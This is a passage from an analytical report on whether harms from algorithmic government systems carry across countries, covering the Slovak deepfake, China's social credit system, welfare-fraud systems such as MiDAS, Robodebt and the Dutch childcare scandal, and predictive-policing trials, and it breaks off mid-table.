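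The 2025 crash rate depends on a mileage estimate that is less certain than the crash count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and from the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 figure, so the conclusion that the rate fell still holds. But the rate itself is a poor forecast for a country with narrower roads or more cyclists, for the same reason that the Los Angeles trial needed adjusting for New York.

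Most uses of AI have no standard measure of exposure like miles driven. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that an estimated 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, yet nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. Hospitals have several possible denominators, and the difficulty is choosing one. They could divide patient harms by the number of AI outputs, clinical decisions informed by a recommendation, or patient visits in which the system was running. If a hospital records 20 harms, 1,000,000 outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 visits, the rate is 0.002%, 0.04% or 0.2%. A hospital abroad with the same rate of harm per output would overestimate its harms a hundredfold if it multiplied the per-visit rate by its number of outputs.

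### The recording said to have swung Slovakia's election

Missing denominators matter most when people treat a single vivid case as a rate. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip circulated of the pro-European opposition leader, Michal Šimečka, seeming to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Slovak rules restrict media discussion of the election just before polling day, which made the clip harder to rebut. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said a digitally altered video had "swung" the election. The technology journalist Casey Newton predicted that the same would probably soon happen in many more countries.

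De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) question the premise of that forecast in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Many commentators had pointed to Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls, but De Nadal and Jančárik think those polls understated Fico's support because his distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls also ask people how they have just voted, so any effect of the clip would already be reflected in their answers. A gap between the exit poll and the official count is therefore evidence of a bad poll and cannot measure the clip's effect.

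Fico's message reportedly already had an audience in Slovakia. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, and many voters had tired of supporting Ukraine. Prominent politicians shared the clip, although Fico did not.

The size of the clip's audience gives a rough check on whether it could have decided the election. Fico's party beat Šimečka's by 22.9% to 18.0%, or about 148,000 votes. The Dial cited estimates that the clip had reached over 100,000 people on Facebook and 30,000 on Instagram. Each voter who switched from Šimečka to Fico would have changed the gap by two votes, so closing it would have taken 74,000 switches, or 57% of an audience of 130,000. If the clip had instead kept Šimečka's supporters at home, 148,000 of them would have had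 to stay home, more than the whole estimated audience.

The true audience was larger, because the clip also spread through chain emails and on Telegram, where nobody can count views reliably. If it was ten times larger, it would have equalled over 40% of everyone who voted, and about 6% of listeners would have had to switch. That is less implausible, but many of the Telegram channels were pro-Fico and their followers did not need persuading. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, argues that the clip played a key role by mobilising disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative for lack of data.

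The elections of 2024 tested Newton's prediction, since nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from generative AI did not happen, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. Part of their explanation is that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. They cite an analysis by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments in American general elections, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate.

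This is strong evidence against treating Slovakia as the first case of a common event, but weaker evidence that no fake recording can ever decide a vote. The experiments tested ordinary campaigning, mostly in the United States, and Simon and Altay reviewed only broadly democratic countries and the tools of 2024. De Nadal and Jančárik are wary of taking reassurance from research on a few countries where people trust the news more. Slovakia's record supports the narrower claim that a fake can spread widely in the last days of a campaign where many people already expect fraud.

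### A score that did not exist

In Slovakia, commentators exaggerated the effect of a real recording, while foreign accounts of China's social credit system described a system that China did not have. In October 2018 the American vice-president, Mike Pence, warned that China's rulers aimed to run an "Orwellian" system centred on a "Social Credit Score" by 2020. Many Western news reports likewise said that the state would give every citizen a single score that rose and fell with their behaviour.

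China's government had published a plan in 2014 to build a "social credit system" by 2020. Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who translates Chinese legislation, argued in *Untrustworthy: Social Credit Isn't What You Think It Is* (2019) that it did not involve such a score. What officials built under that name was a patchwork:

- Government blacklists, the best known of which is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who fail to obey court judgments, often by not paying debts. People on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.
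- Files on companies' compliance with regulations. Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute on China, found in 2021 that companies were the system's main target.
- Points schemes in some cities. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each resident 1,000 points to start with.
- Sesame Credit, a voluntary commercial score run by an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, which foreign reports often mistook for the government's scheme.

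Genia Kostka, a political scientist, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018. About 80% said they used a commercial credit scheme, and only 7% knew they were part of a government one.

A forecaster who relied on the foreign reports would have greatly overestimated exposure, counting all 1.4 billion people in China when the harshest penalties fell on people on particular lists. They would also have got the mechanism wrong, because the court's travel bans need only a list of names that ticket sellers check, not a behavioural score or machine learning. China's real record would be more useful to a government planning a blacklist of debtors than to one planning a citizen score, but the popular account suggests the opposite. The real system can still harm people by wrongly listing them, which can stop them from travelling.

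### Reporting duties and the data that would settle the dispute

Laws that require companies to report incidents could improve the record. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report them to the EU's AI Office. In April 2026, Santoro expected the Act's incident-reporting provisions to take effect that August.

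An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers can hardly report on high-risk systems before the rules for them apply, so reports about welfare or credit software will probably not begin before December 2027. The duty on general-purpose models with systemic risk was not postponed and is the one in operation now.

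Neither duty will produce a public count. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and only extreme events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model. Voluntary disclosure does not fill the gap, since the paper found that among 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the American securities regulator, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

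*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses design choices such as whether to collect near misses as well as actual harm. Near misses would help forecasters because they are more common than disasters and so give a usable rate sooner. But a reporting system includes only what someone notices and chooses or is required to report.

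The three views differ on the rates for similar people in different countries, and more incident reports cannot resolve this. To resolve it, agencies would have to publish how many decisions their software influenced, counted in the same unit everywhere. Auditors would then have to check a random sample of those decisions, including ones nobody complained about, and record the features that might change the harm rate, such as irregular income and whether an official reviewed the case. The results would show whether people with the same features face similar false accusation rates in different countries, as the middle view predicts.

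Such audits don't need to be large. Checking about 1,150 randomly chosen claims in each country would give auditors an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a false accusation rate of 2% and one of 4%. Five countries would need about 5,750 checks in total for one group of claimants. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions flagged some 300,000 housing benefit claims for review in three years, more than fifty times that number.

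## Do the same design faults recur? Welfare fraud systems

Random audits would show whether harm rates carry over from one country to another. Until agencies run them, forecasters can at least check whether the same design faults recur, because courts and inquiries have described step by step how several failed welfare systems worked.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits, rule on it and collect the money. Gilman reports that the system cost $47 million and that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including almost all its fraud investigators. A contractor had recommended automation because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, which they thought too harsh. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District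 of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, set out how a case proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared the benefits each claimant had received with the wages that employers had reported for the same quarter. The agency asked employers to list wages week by week. If an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it by 13 and assigned an equal share to every week, including weeks when the person had not worked.
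2. When wages and benefits fell in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the claim and issued a questionnaire. It searched six years of records, so many of these people had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their online accounts. Some got a generic email that did not mention fraud. Others got a letter at their last known address, and the agency did not correct its records when letters came back.
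3. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If no reply came, MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. It did the same if they ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for claiming, or answered that someone else had filed the claim, even if they also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. The agency demanded the money back with interest of 1% a month, plus a penalty of twice the sum, or four times if the sum was $500 or more. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it could go on to seize tax refunds and wages.

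One plaintiff's notice listed wages of $733.45 for each of 13 weeks and an overpayment of $362 a week. The debt came to $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. The plaintiff argued that the weekly wages were identical because MiDAS had divided a quarterly total evenly across the weeks. The identical amounts strongly suggest that it did, but they don't show whether the plaintiff had worked in those weeks. The plaintiff later admitted fraud in a settlement during bankruptcy.

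Gilman, drawing on an earlier appeal ruling, writes that no human took part in these decisions. The plaintiffs first made a similar claim but dropped it after seeing the agency's records, and argued instead that human oversight was cursory. Staff who decided cases applied the same decision trees as the software. An agency in another jurisdiction can therefore keep its staff and still reproduce the fault if it makes them follow the same rules.

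### What the 93% measures

In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93% of the findings the state had re-examined were wrong. Reviewers had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they examined (Associated Press, 2017). A later Associated Press report (2017) said the computer alone had decided these cases.

The agency then turned to cases with some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave interim results in May, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave final results in August.

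| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures imply that reviewers reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, so a forecaster who used 93% as the error rate for the whole system would overstate it.

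Findings that involved an investigator were still wrong 44% of the time, about half the error rate of findings the computer made alone. This suggests that involving staff reduces errors, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, because the computer passed only some cases to investigators.

People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of them had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Michigan had wrongly called them fraudsters and overcharged them, but some of the debt was real. The share of accused people who had made no mistake must therefore be lower than 93%, and Michigan's figures do not include it.

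In the interim review of cases with staff involvement, averaging explained 72% of the reversals, or about a third of all the findings reviewed. In the cases that federal monitors examined, MiDAS had based most of its findings of deliberate fraud on the claimant's failure to return the questionnaire. Reviewers later overturned every finding based on a failure to respond. Averaging and treating non-response as fraud could therefore each cause harm without the other.

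Estimates of how many people the agency accused vary too. Gilman gives over 40,000, the agency's final review covered 49,910, and a spreadsheet that the state produced for the lawsuit lists 67,740 people whose fraud cases involved MiDAS in some way.

Estimates of the number of bankruptcies vary more widely. Gilman gives "more than a thousand" in one place and "over 11,000" in another. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies* relayed an early newspaper estimate of hundreds, and Michigan House Democrats later said the agency had disclosed 1,100. The agency's count is the best available. A total of 11,000 would mean that more than a fifth of the 49,910 people had gone bankrupt, and it may be a one-digit error. Even the 1,100 includes people who might have gone bankrupt anyway, since everyone accused had recently been out of work.

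### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia began Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and that it relied heavily on averaging. Michigan had bought its system from contractors, so a shared vendor cannot explain why both systems used averaging.

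In the earlier example, the claimant earned A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and truthfully reported earning nothing in the other 13 fortnights. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. To calculate the resulting debt, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and the agency withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

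| | Earnings per fortnight while claiming | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Debt over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$500 | A$5,850 |

The honest claimant gets a bill for A$5,850. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming would have the same annual total, but would really owe A$5,850. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for payslips, not proof of a debt. The Michigan court similarly saw nothing inherently wrong with using averaged wages to investigate an overpayment, but held that a fraud finding based on them alone was neither fair nor impartial.

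Averaging does no harm when the employment dates are exact. If the employer had recorded that the job ran from July to December, the A$26,000 would have been averaged to A$2,000 in each of those 13 fortnights and nothing afterwards. According to passages of the Royal Commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the scheme averaged pay over the "declared period", so its accuracy depended heavily on how precisely employers had declared that period. Michigan's MiDAS had a similar weakness, because it averaged pay only when employers left out the weekly figures. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

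Before 2015, Australian officials averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department averaged it automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that the department accepted. The department also wanted to reduce human involvement, preferably to none. The new harm came from combining averaging with the removal of the compliance officers who used to check the results.

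Moynihan's *Robodebt* explains that people who got a letter had to respond on a website. The letter did not give the period of the supposed overpayment or a telephone number. Under the small print, anyone who clicked "Next" at the bottom of a long legal text admitted the debt. If a recipient ignored several notices, the department registered the debt, took any tax refund and passed what was still owed to private collectors. Officers complained in early 2016 that the department was imposing debts without proof, but its leaders dismissed the complaints. They measured success by gross savings, and the government expected to save A$4.77 billion.

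*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Gilman cites a higher figure of 526,000 people who received an illegitimate notice, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion, while Gilman puts it at A$1.8 billion.

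The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, and later reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the catalogue entry for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The final report described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission also found that the scheme had shifted the burden of proof onto recipients (Qian, *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, 2025).

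### The Dutch childcare scandal

The Dutch tax authorities' system gave applicants for childcare benefit a risk score instead of averaging their income, and officials examined the files of people with high scores. Nationality was one of the things that raised the score. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be identified for fraud.

A separate all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debts. If parents could not document a small part of their childcare costs, the authorities demanded the whole benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of it would owe the full €10,000, rather than the €300 due under proportionate recovery.

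To separate the two effects, suppose that officials check 2% of parents with only Dutch nationality and 7% of other parents, and that 30% of those checked have a €300 gap in their paperwork.

| | Expected loss, Dutch nationality only | Expected loss, other parents |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate recovery | €1.80 | €6.30 |
| Full repayment | €60 | €210 |

The profiling multiplies the loss for parents with another nationality by 3.5, and the rule multiplies it for everyone by 33.

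As many as 30,000 parents in the Netherlands faced accusations. Gilman reports that over 1,600 children went into foster care and that the government resigned in January 2021. She also cites a finding that in 94% of cases the authorities could not show wrongful intent. The similarity to Michigan's 93% is a coincidence. The Michigan figure comes from a review of findings that a computer made by itself, while the Dutch figure comes from cases in which officials had examined the file. Because the two figures measure different things about different processes, together they don't show that welfare algorithms are wrong about nineteen times in twenty.

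### What a forecaster could have predicted in 2015

By the end of 2015, an outsider could have learned a good deal about MiDAS. Claimants had sued in April, the agency had stopped its automatic fraud findings in August, and the federal Department of Labor had listed the problems with those findings in November. The 93% error rate came out a year later, so a forecaster would have known how the system went wrong but not how often. Robodebt had begun in 2015, and most of its notices were still to come.

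| What federal monitors found in Michigan | What happened in Australia |
|---|---|
| The agency sometimes based overpayments on estimated wages | The department averaged annual income |
| MiDAS found deliberate fraud without staff judgement, often because nobody had replied | The department treated silence as acceptance of the debt |
| Questionnaires left little room to explain | Claimants had to use an online form, and clicking "Next" could count as an admission |
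| Notices did not clearly give the reason for suspicion | Letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt |
| The agency did not check whether messages had arrived | Letters went to whatever address the department had on file |

Each of the five faults had a close counterpart in Australia. A forecaster who compared the designs and knew that Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight could have predicted false debts for people with uneven earnings. The two countries did not need to be alike in other ways for this comparison to work.

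The forecaster would still have got the scale wrong. Michigan has about 10 million people and Australia had about 24 million, so multiplying Michigan's 40,000 to 67,740 accused people by 2.4 gives between 96,000 and 163,000. The actual figure was about 433,000, roughly three to four and a half times as many. A large part of the error came from coverage, because MiDAS handled unemployment insurance in one state, whereas Robodebt reached several kinds of benefit. The forecaster would also have got the penalty wrong. State law set Michigan's fourfold penalty, but Australia's scheme raised debts without formally finding fraud, although the minister responsible said on television that people might end up in prison.

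The same forecaster would have done worse on the Netherlands. That system was already running, so the useful prediction in 2015 was that it was doing harm nobody had yet reported. A forecaster who checked it for averaged income or automatic findings would have found neither and might have declared it safe. Michigan's record also gave no reason to look at nationality. Asking what happens to a person who cannot prove an accusation wrong would have brought the forecaster closer, because Dutch parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what evidence was missing. But that broader question would also have flagged many systems that never caused a scandal, since benefit offices commonly ask claimants for documents.

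### Unequal checks in France, Denmark and Sweden

The later European cases resemble the Dutch profiling more than the American averaging. Campaigners who obtained the code of France's family benefits agency found that having a low income, being unemployed or living in a poor neighbourhood raised a person's risk score. Amnesty International reported that Danish officials used signs of foreign ties to choose whom to investigate. In Sweden, journalists found that the social insurance agency's model disproportionately selected women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds for checks on a benefit for parents of sick children.

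The main complaint in all three countries is about who gets checked. Suppose two groups have 100,000 claimants each, and 3% of claims in each group contain errors. An agency checks 6% of the first group and 2% of the second, choosing people at random within each. It checks 5,820 people with correct claims in the first group and 1,940 in the second, and finds 180 errors in the first and 60 in the second. If the agency trains its next model on the errors it found, it will conclude that the first group makes three times as many errors, although the true rates are equal. Nobody in this example receives a false debt, but people in the first group are three times as likely to face a needless inquiry and perhaps a suspended payment.

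A group can also be selected more often because its members make more errors, for instance if their incomes vary more. The agency can test this by checking a random sample from each group and comparing the error rates. Even if the rates differ, Amnesty's human rights objection to scoring people by nationality would still apply.

These cases are a fair test of how well the Dutch record forecasts harms elsewhere. That record pointed to profiling as a risk, and profiling of similar groups was found in three other wealthy European states. The full-repayment rule, which caused most of the financial damage, was part of Dutch benefit policy, so using similar software elsewhere would not reproduce it.

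### Wrongful exclusion in Telangana and South Africa

The Indian state of Telangana combined government databases to find households that were too well off for subsidised food. In an investigation that Gilman quotes, journalists found that fraud algorithms in India had "wrongly tagged slum dwellers as car owners" and inflated the incomes of poor widows, causing several thousand poor people to lose their food rations. Officials required the people they had removed to prove that they qualified, and often kept the algorithm's decision even when people proved it.

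Matching names across databases produces errors of this kind wherever people share names or spell them in several ways. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If a state compares 5 million households with its vehicle register and links 0.2% of them to someone else's car, 10,000 households lose their rations. The Indian system had no averaging step, but like Robodebt, it treated a rough proxy for a fact about the household as proof of that fact.

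South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand a month, is another example. The government launched it in 2020 for people with no income and checked applicants automatically against bank accounts and official databases. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and appeals were online too. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government put the target group at 18.3 million. The rules and some people's circumstances also changed, so the drop doesn't measure wrongful refusals, but it is too large to dismiss.

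In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. According to *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026), Judge Leonard Twala said the system's design had an ulterior purpose of excluding people. If so, the exclusions were partly intended, and a more accurate database would not have prevented all of them.

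The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that brought the case cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The groups' figures are hard to reconcile with a working appeals process. If a third of refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical, an accurate process would overturn about 33 of every 100 refusals appealed, but this one overturned about 1.

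At the hearing in August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. A judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when Damons reported that the Department of Social Development could not settle its policy on basic income support without the ruling (2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

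### Which faults recurred

| System | What stood in for proof | Income averaged? | Who had to disprove it | Role of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Quarterly wage total, or silence | Yes | Claimant | Agency cut staff; the rest followed the same rules |
| Australia | Annual income total, or silence | Yes | Claimant | Department removed compliance officers |
| Netherlands | Gaps in paperwork after a high risk score | No | Parent | Officials examined files |
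| France, Denmark, Sweden | Nothing; the score selected people for checks | No | Varied with the check | Officials carried out checks |
| Telangana | Matches with other databases | No | Household | Officials often deferred to the software |
| South Africa | Bank deposits and database matches | No | Applicant, online | Automated verdicts were often final |

Income averaging recurred only in Michigan and Australia, where benefits depended on income over short periods but the wage data covered longer ones. A forecaster can check for that combination before any software runs. The reversed burden of proof was much more common, appearing in Telangana and South Africa as well as in the three best-known scandals, so it is the better warning sign, though a less specific one.

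Michigan, Australia and, in effect, South Africa all removed staff. But the Dutch and Indian systems did serious harm with officials in place, so keeping staff does not always prevent harm. Staff also seem to need the information and the authority to overrule the software. Australia's earlier use of averaging, in which officers often obtained the recipient's agreement, is some evidence that staff can prevent harm when they have both.

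All these systems came to attention because something went wrong, so the table cannot show how often a reversed burden of proof leads to mass harm. To find out, researchers would need to record the same features at benefit agencies that match income data but have had no scandal.

An agency could also test the faults separately on old cases. It would take a random sample of closed claims for which it holds payslips and process each one four times, covering every combination of averaged or actual earnings with silence counted as guilt or referred to an officer. Checking the results against the payslips would show which version produced the most false debts, and nobody would receive a notice. Michigan could do part of this from its existing files. Its agency reviewed 62,784 findings, but the percentages it published on why findings failed cover only 6,872 reversals, all in cases with staff involvement.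 The same breakdown for the cases that the computer decided alone would show how much of the harm came from averaging, which other countries can avoid by using better wage data, and how much came from counting silence as guilt.

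## Does exported software behave the same? Predictive policing

The welfare agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each ran a different program, so a forecaster could compare their designs but could not follow one product from place to place. That is possible with predictive policing software, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can act first. One American product, PredPol, went from California to police forces in England and Uruguay, and researchers tested it against human crime analysts in all three places.

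### Boxes on a map and names on a list

PredPol forecasts places. It divides a police district into boxes 150 metres (about 500 feet) wide and ranks them by the crime it expects in each. The model comes from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and a burglary seems to do the same for further burglaries, partly because burglars return to streets they know. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, write the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* as

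λ<sub>n</sub>(t) = μ<sub>n</sub> + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(t − tᵢ)</sup>

μ<sub>n</sub> is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary increase for every earlier crime in the box. In each term, tᵢ is the time of that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades.

Suppose box A has a background rate of 0.03 burglaries a day and no recent crime, while box B has a background rate of 0.02 and had a burglary this morning. With θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, the burglary initially adds 0.02 to box B's rate, which puts it above box A at 0.04. This increase halves in about seven days, after which box B falls back below box A. The software re-estimates the rates daily and gives each patrol shift a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates. Officers visit these boxes when free, and their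 presence is supposed to deter offenders.

Chicago's police made forecasts about people rather than places. In late 2013 a commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. *To predict and serve?* (2016) reports that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". The Chicago Sun-Times later obtained the department's database and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, according to the investigative news site The Markup (2021). A mistake on such a list affects one person, while a wrongly chosen box on a map affects everyone who lives in it or walks through it. Because the two kinds of system have different units of exposure, a harm rate from one cannot be used for the other. The European Union also treats them differently, prohibiting some forecasts about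 individuals but not maps of this kind.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's model with crime analysts who chose the same number of boxes on a map by hand. In Kent, in south-east England, the software and one analyst each picked 20 boxes per shift in two districts, on 58 days in early 2013. Patrol officers received neither set, so the test measured only how much crime occurred inside each set of boxes. The researchers made a similar comparison in the Southwest Division of the Los Angeles police, using the days when officers had not received the boxes being evaluated.

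| District | Crime in the analyst's boxes | Crime in the software's boxes | Ratio | Land in the boxes | Software's share of crime ÷ share of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.2 | 1.32% | 3.5 |
| Maidstone, Kent | 6.8% | 9.8% | 1.4 | 0.11% | 85.2 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 4.0% | 6.8% | 1.7 | 0.12% | 55.7 |

The software did better than the analyst in all three districts. The last column, a common measure of accuracy, varies far more than the ratio, mostly because of geography. Twenty boxes cover 0.45 square kilometres, a noticeable part of a dense Los Angeles division but a tiny part of an English district of 393 square kilometres. Another force using the software would probably get a lower figure than Maidstone's 85.

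Even the ratio depends on which analysts the software replaces. Kent's analyst worked mainly from the homes, workplaces and associates of known prolific offenders, while the Los Angeles analysts followed the past week's crimes. Kent's approach did better, which may be why the software had less to add there. The software's advantage varies with the quality of local analysts, which a foreign trial cannot measure.

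Only the Los Angeles trial measured whether crime fell. It covered 510 days across three divisions. Each day a random draw decided whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's, and the maps looked identical. The researchers compared each day's crime with the time officers spent in the boxes, and estimated that 1,000 minutes in the software's boxes prevented about one crime. Officers spent 31 minutes a day in each of 20 boxes, or about 4,300 minutes a week. That would mean 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58, a reduction of 7.4%.

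The analysts' maps were associated with an estimated reduction of 3.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the software did better than the analysts, because the difference between them is about three quarters of its standard error. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later paper on the same trial, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede that the data cannot show a larger drop under the software. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews crime programmes, still presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant gain over the analysts. An official abroad who relied on that summary would assume a benefit that the trial did not establish.

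The researchers also randomised only the maps, not the time officers spent patrolling the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they had nothing more urgent to do, and they had less free time on days with many crimes. Crime and patrol time could therefore move in opposite directions even if patrols deterred nobody.

Two of the seven authors, Mohler and Brantingham, had founded PredPol, and five of the seven held its stock. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. The authors disclosed these ties, which do not make the results wrong but do make independent tests more valuable.

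### Kent cancels and Montevideo finds no difference

Kent had already begun to use the software on patrol. A four-month trial in the north of the county coincided with a 6% fall in street violence, and the force extended the system to the whole county in 2013. Press accounts of the trial mention no comparison area, so violence might have fallen anyway. Crime rose in the first year of wider use, which the police attributed to officers not knowing how to use the software, according to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. KentOnline reported that the force let the contract lapse in March 2018 after reviewing the system, which cost £100,000 a year.

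Superintendent John Phillips said that the software had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was "more challenging" to show that the force had reduced crime with that information. The cancellation is weak evidence that the software failed, because Kent was also adopting a new policing model and had fewer resources for patrols. The cancellation does fit the 2013 test, in which the software remained accurate in Kent but nobody measured its effect on crime.

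In a better test of the software's benefit, Uruguayan police randomly assigned half of Montevideo's precincts to the American software and half to local crime analysts. *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015), a set of slides hosted by the Latin American development bank CAF, identifies the software as PredPol and describes both methods. PredPol chose ten boxes per precinct for every eight-hour shift, while the analysts drew heat maps of recent crime once a month. Officers in both groups rotated between the marked places.

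The researchers found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups of precincts and concluded that local analysts were more cost-effective. The slides also report equal predictive accuracy and similar trends in robbery, even though the software updated its forecast three times a day and the analysts used monthly maps.

The Montevideo trial found no significant difference between the software and local analysts, but it was probably too small to detect an advantage as small as the one in Los Angeles. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations in the crime rate, at a significance level of 10%. A Los Angeles division had about 8.3 of the target crimes a day. If that number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be √8.3, or 2.9. The gap between the 7.4% and 3.5% reductions there is 0.32 crimes a day, or 0.11 standard deviations.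 This comparison is rough, because Montevideo's crime figures will have varied for other reasons too. The trial is evidence against claims that the software is much better than local analysts, but the software could still be slightly better.

A second experiment in the city suggests that patrol time was a bigger obstacle than prediction. Officers had serious difficulty spending the planned time at the marked places, so the police tried a specially trained patrol force. It spent 20% more time at its assigned sites than other officers did, and robberies fell by 30% during high-crime shifts, though not at other times. A force without enough officers to act on forecasts should not expect much from buying better ones, wherever they come from.

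### Other cities and other software

Evaluations of similar systems that police developed or bought in their own countries make it less likely that export explains any failure of PredPol abroad. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of an American workshop, covers the trials in Philadelphia and Shreveport. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) also describes the one in Pittsburgh. Researchers from the RAND Corporation evaluated Chicago's list, a Max Planck Institute evaluated the German software PRECOBS, and the Dutch police academy studied the Crime Anticipation System, which the Dutch police built themselves.

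| Place | What the system forecast | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Property and violent crime in small zones | Randomised | 31% less property crime with marked cars; no difference in violent crime |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | Property crime in 400-foot squares | Randomised | No significant reduction |
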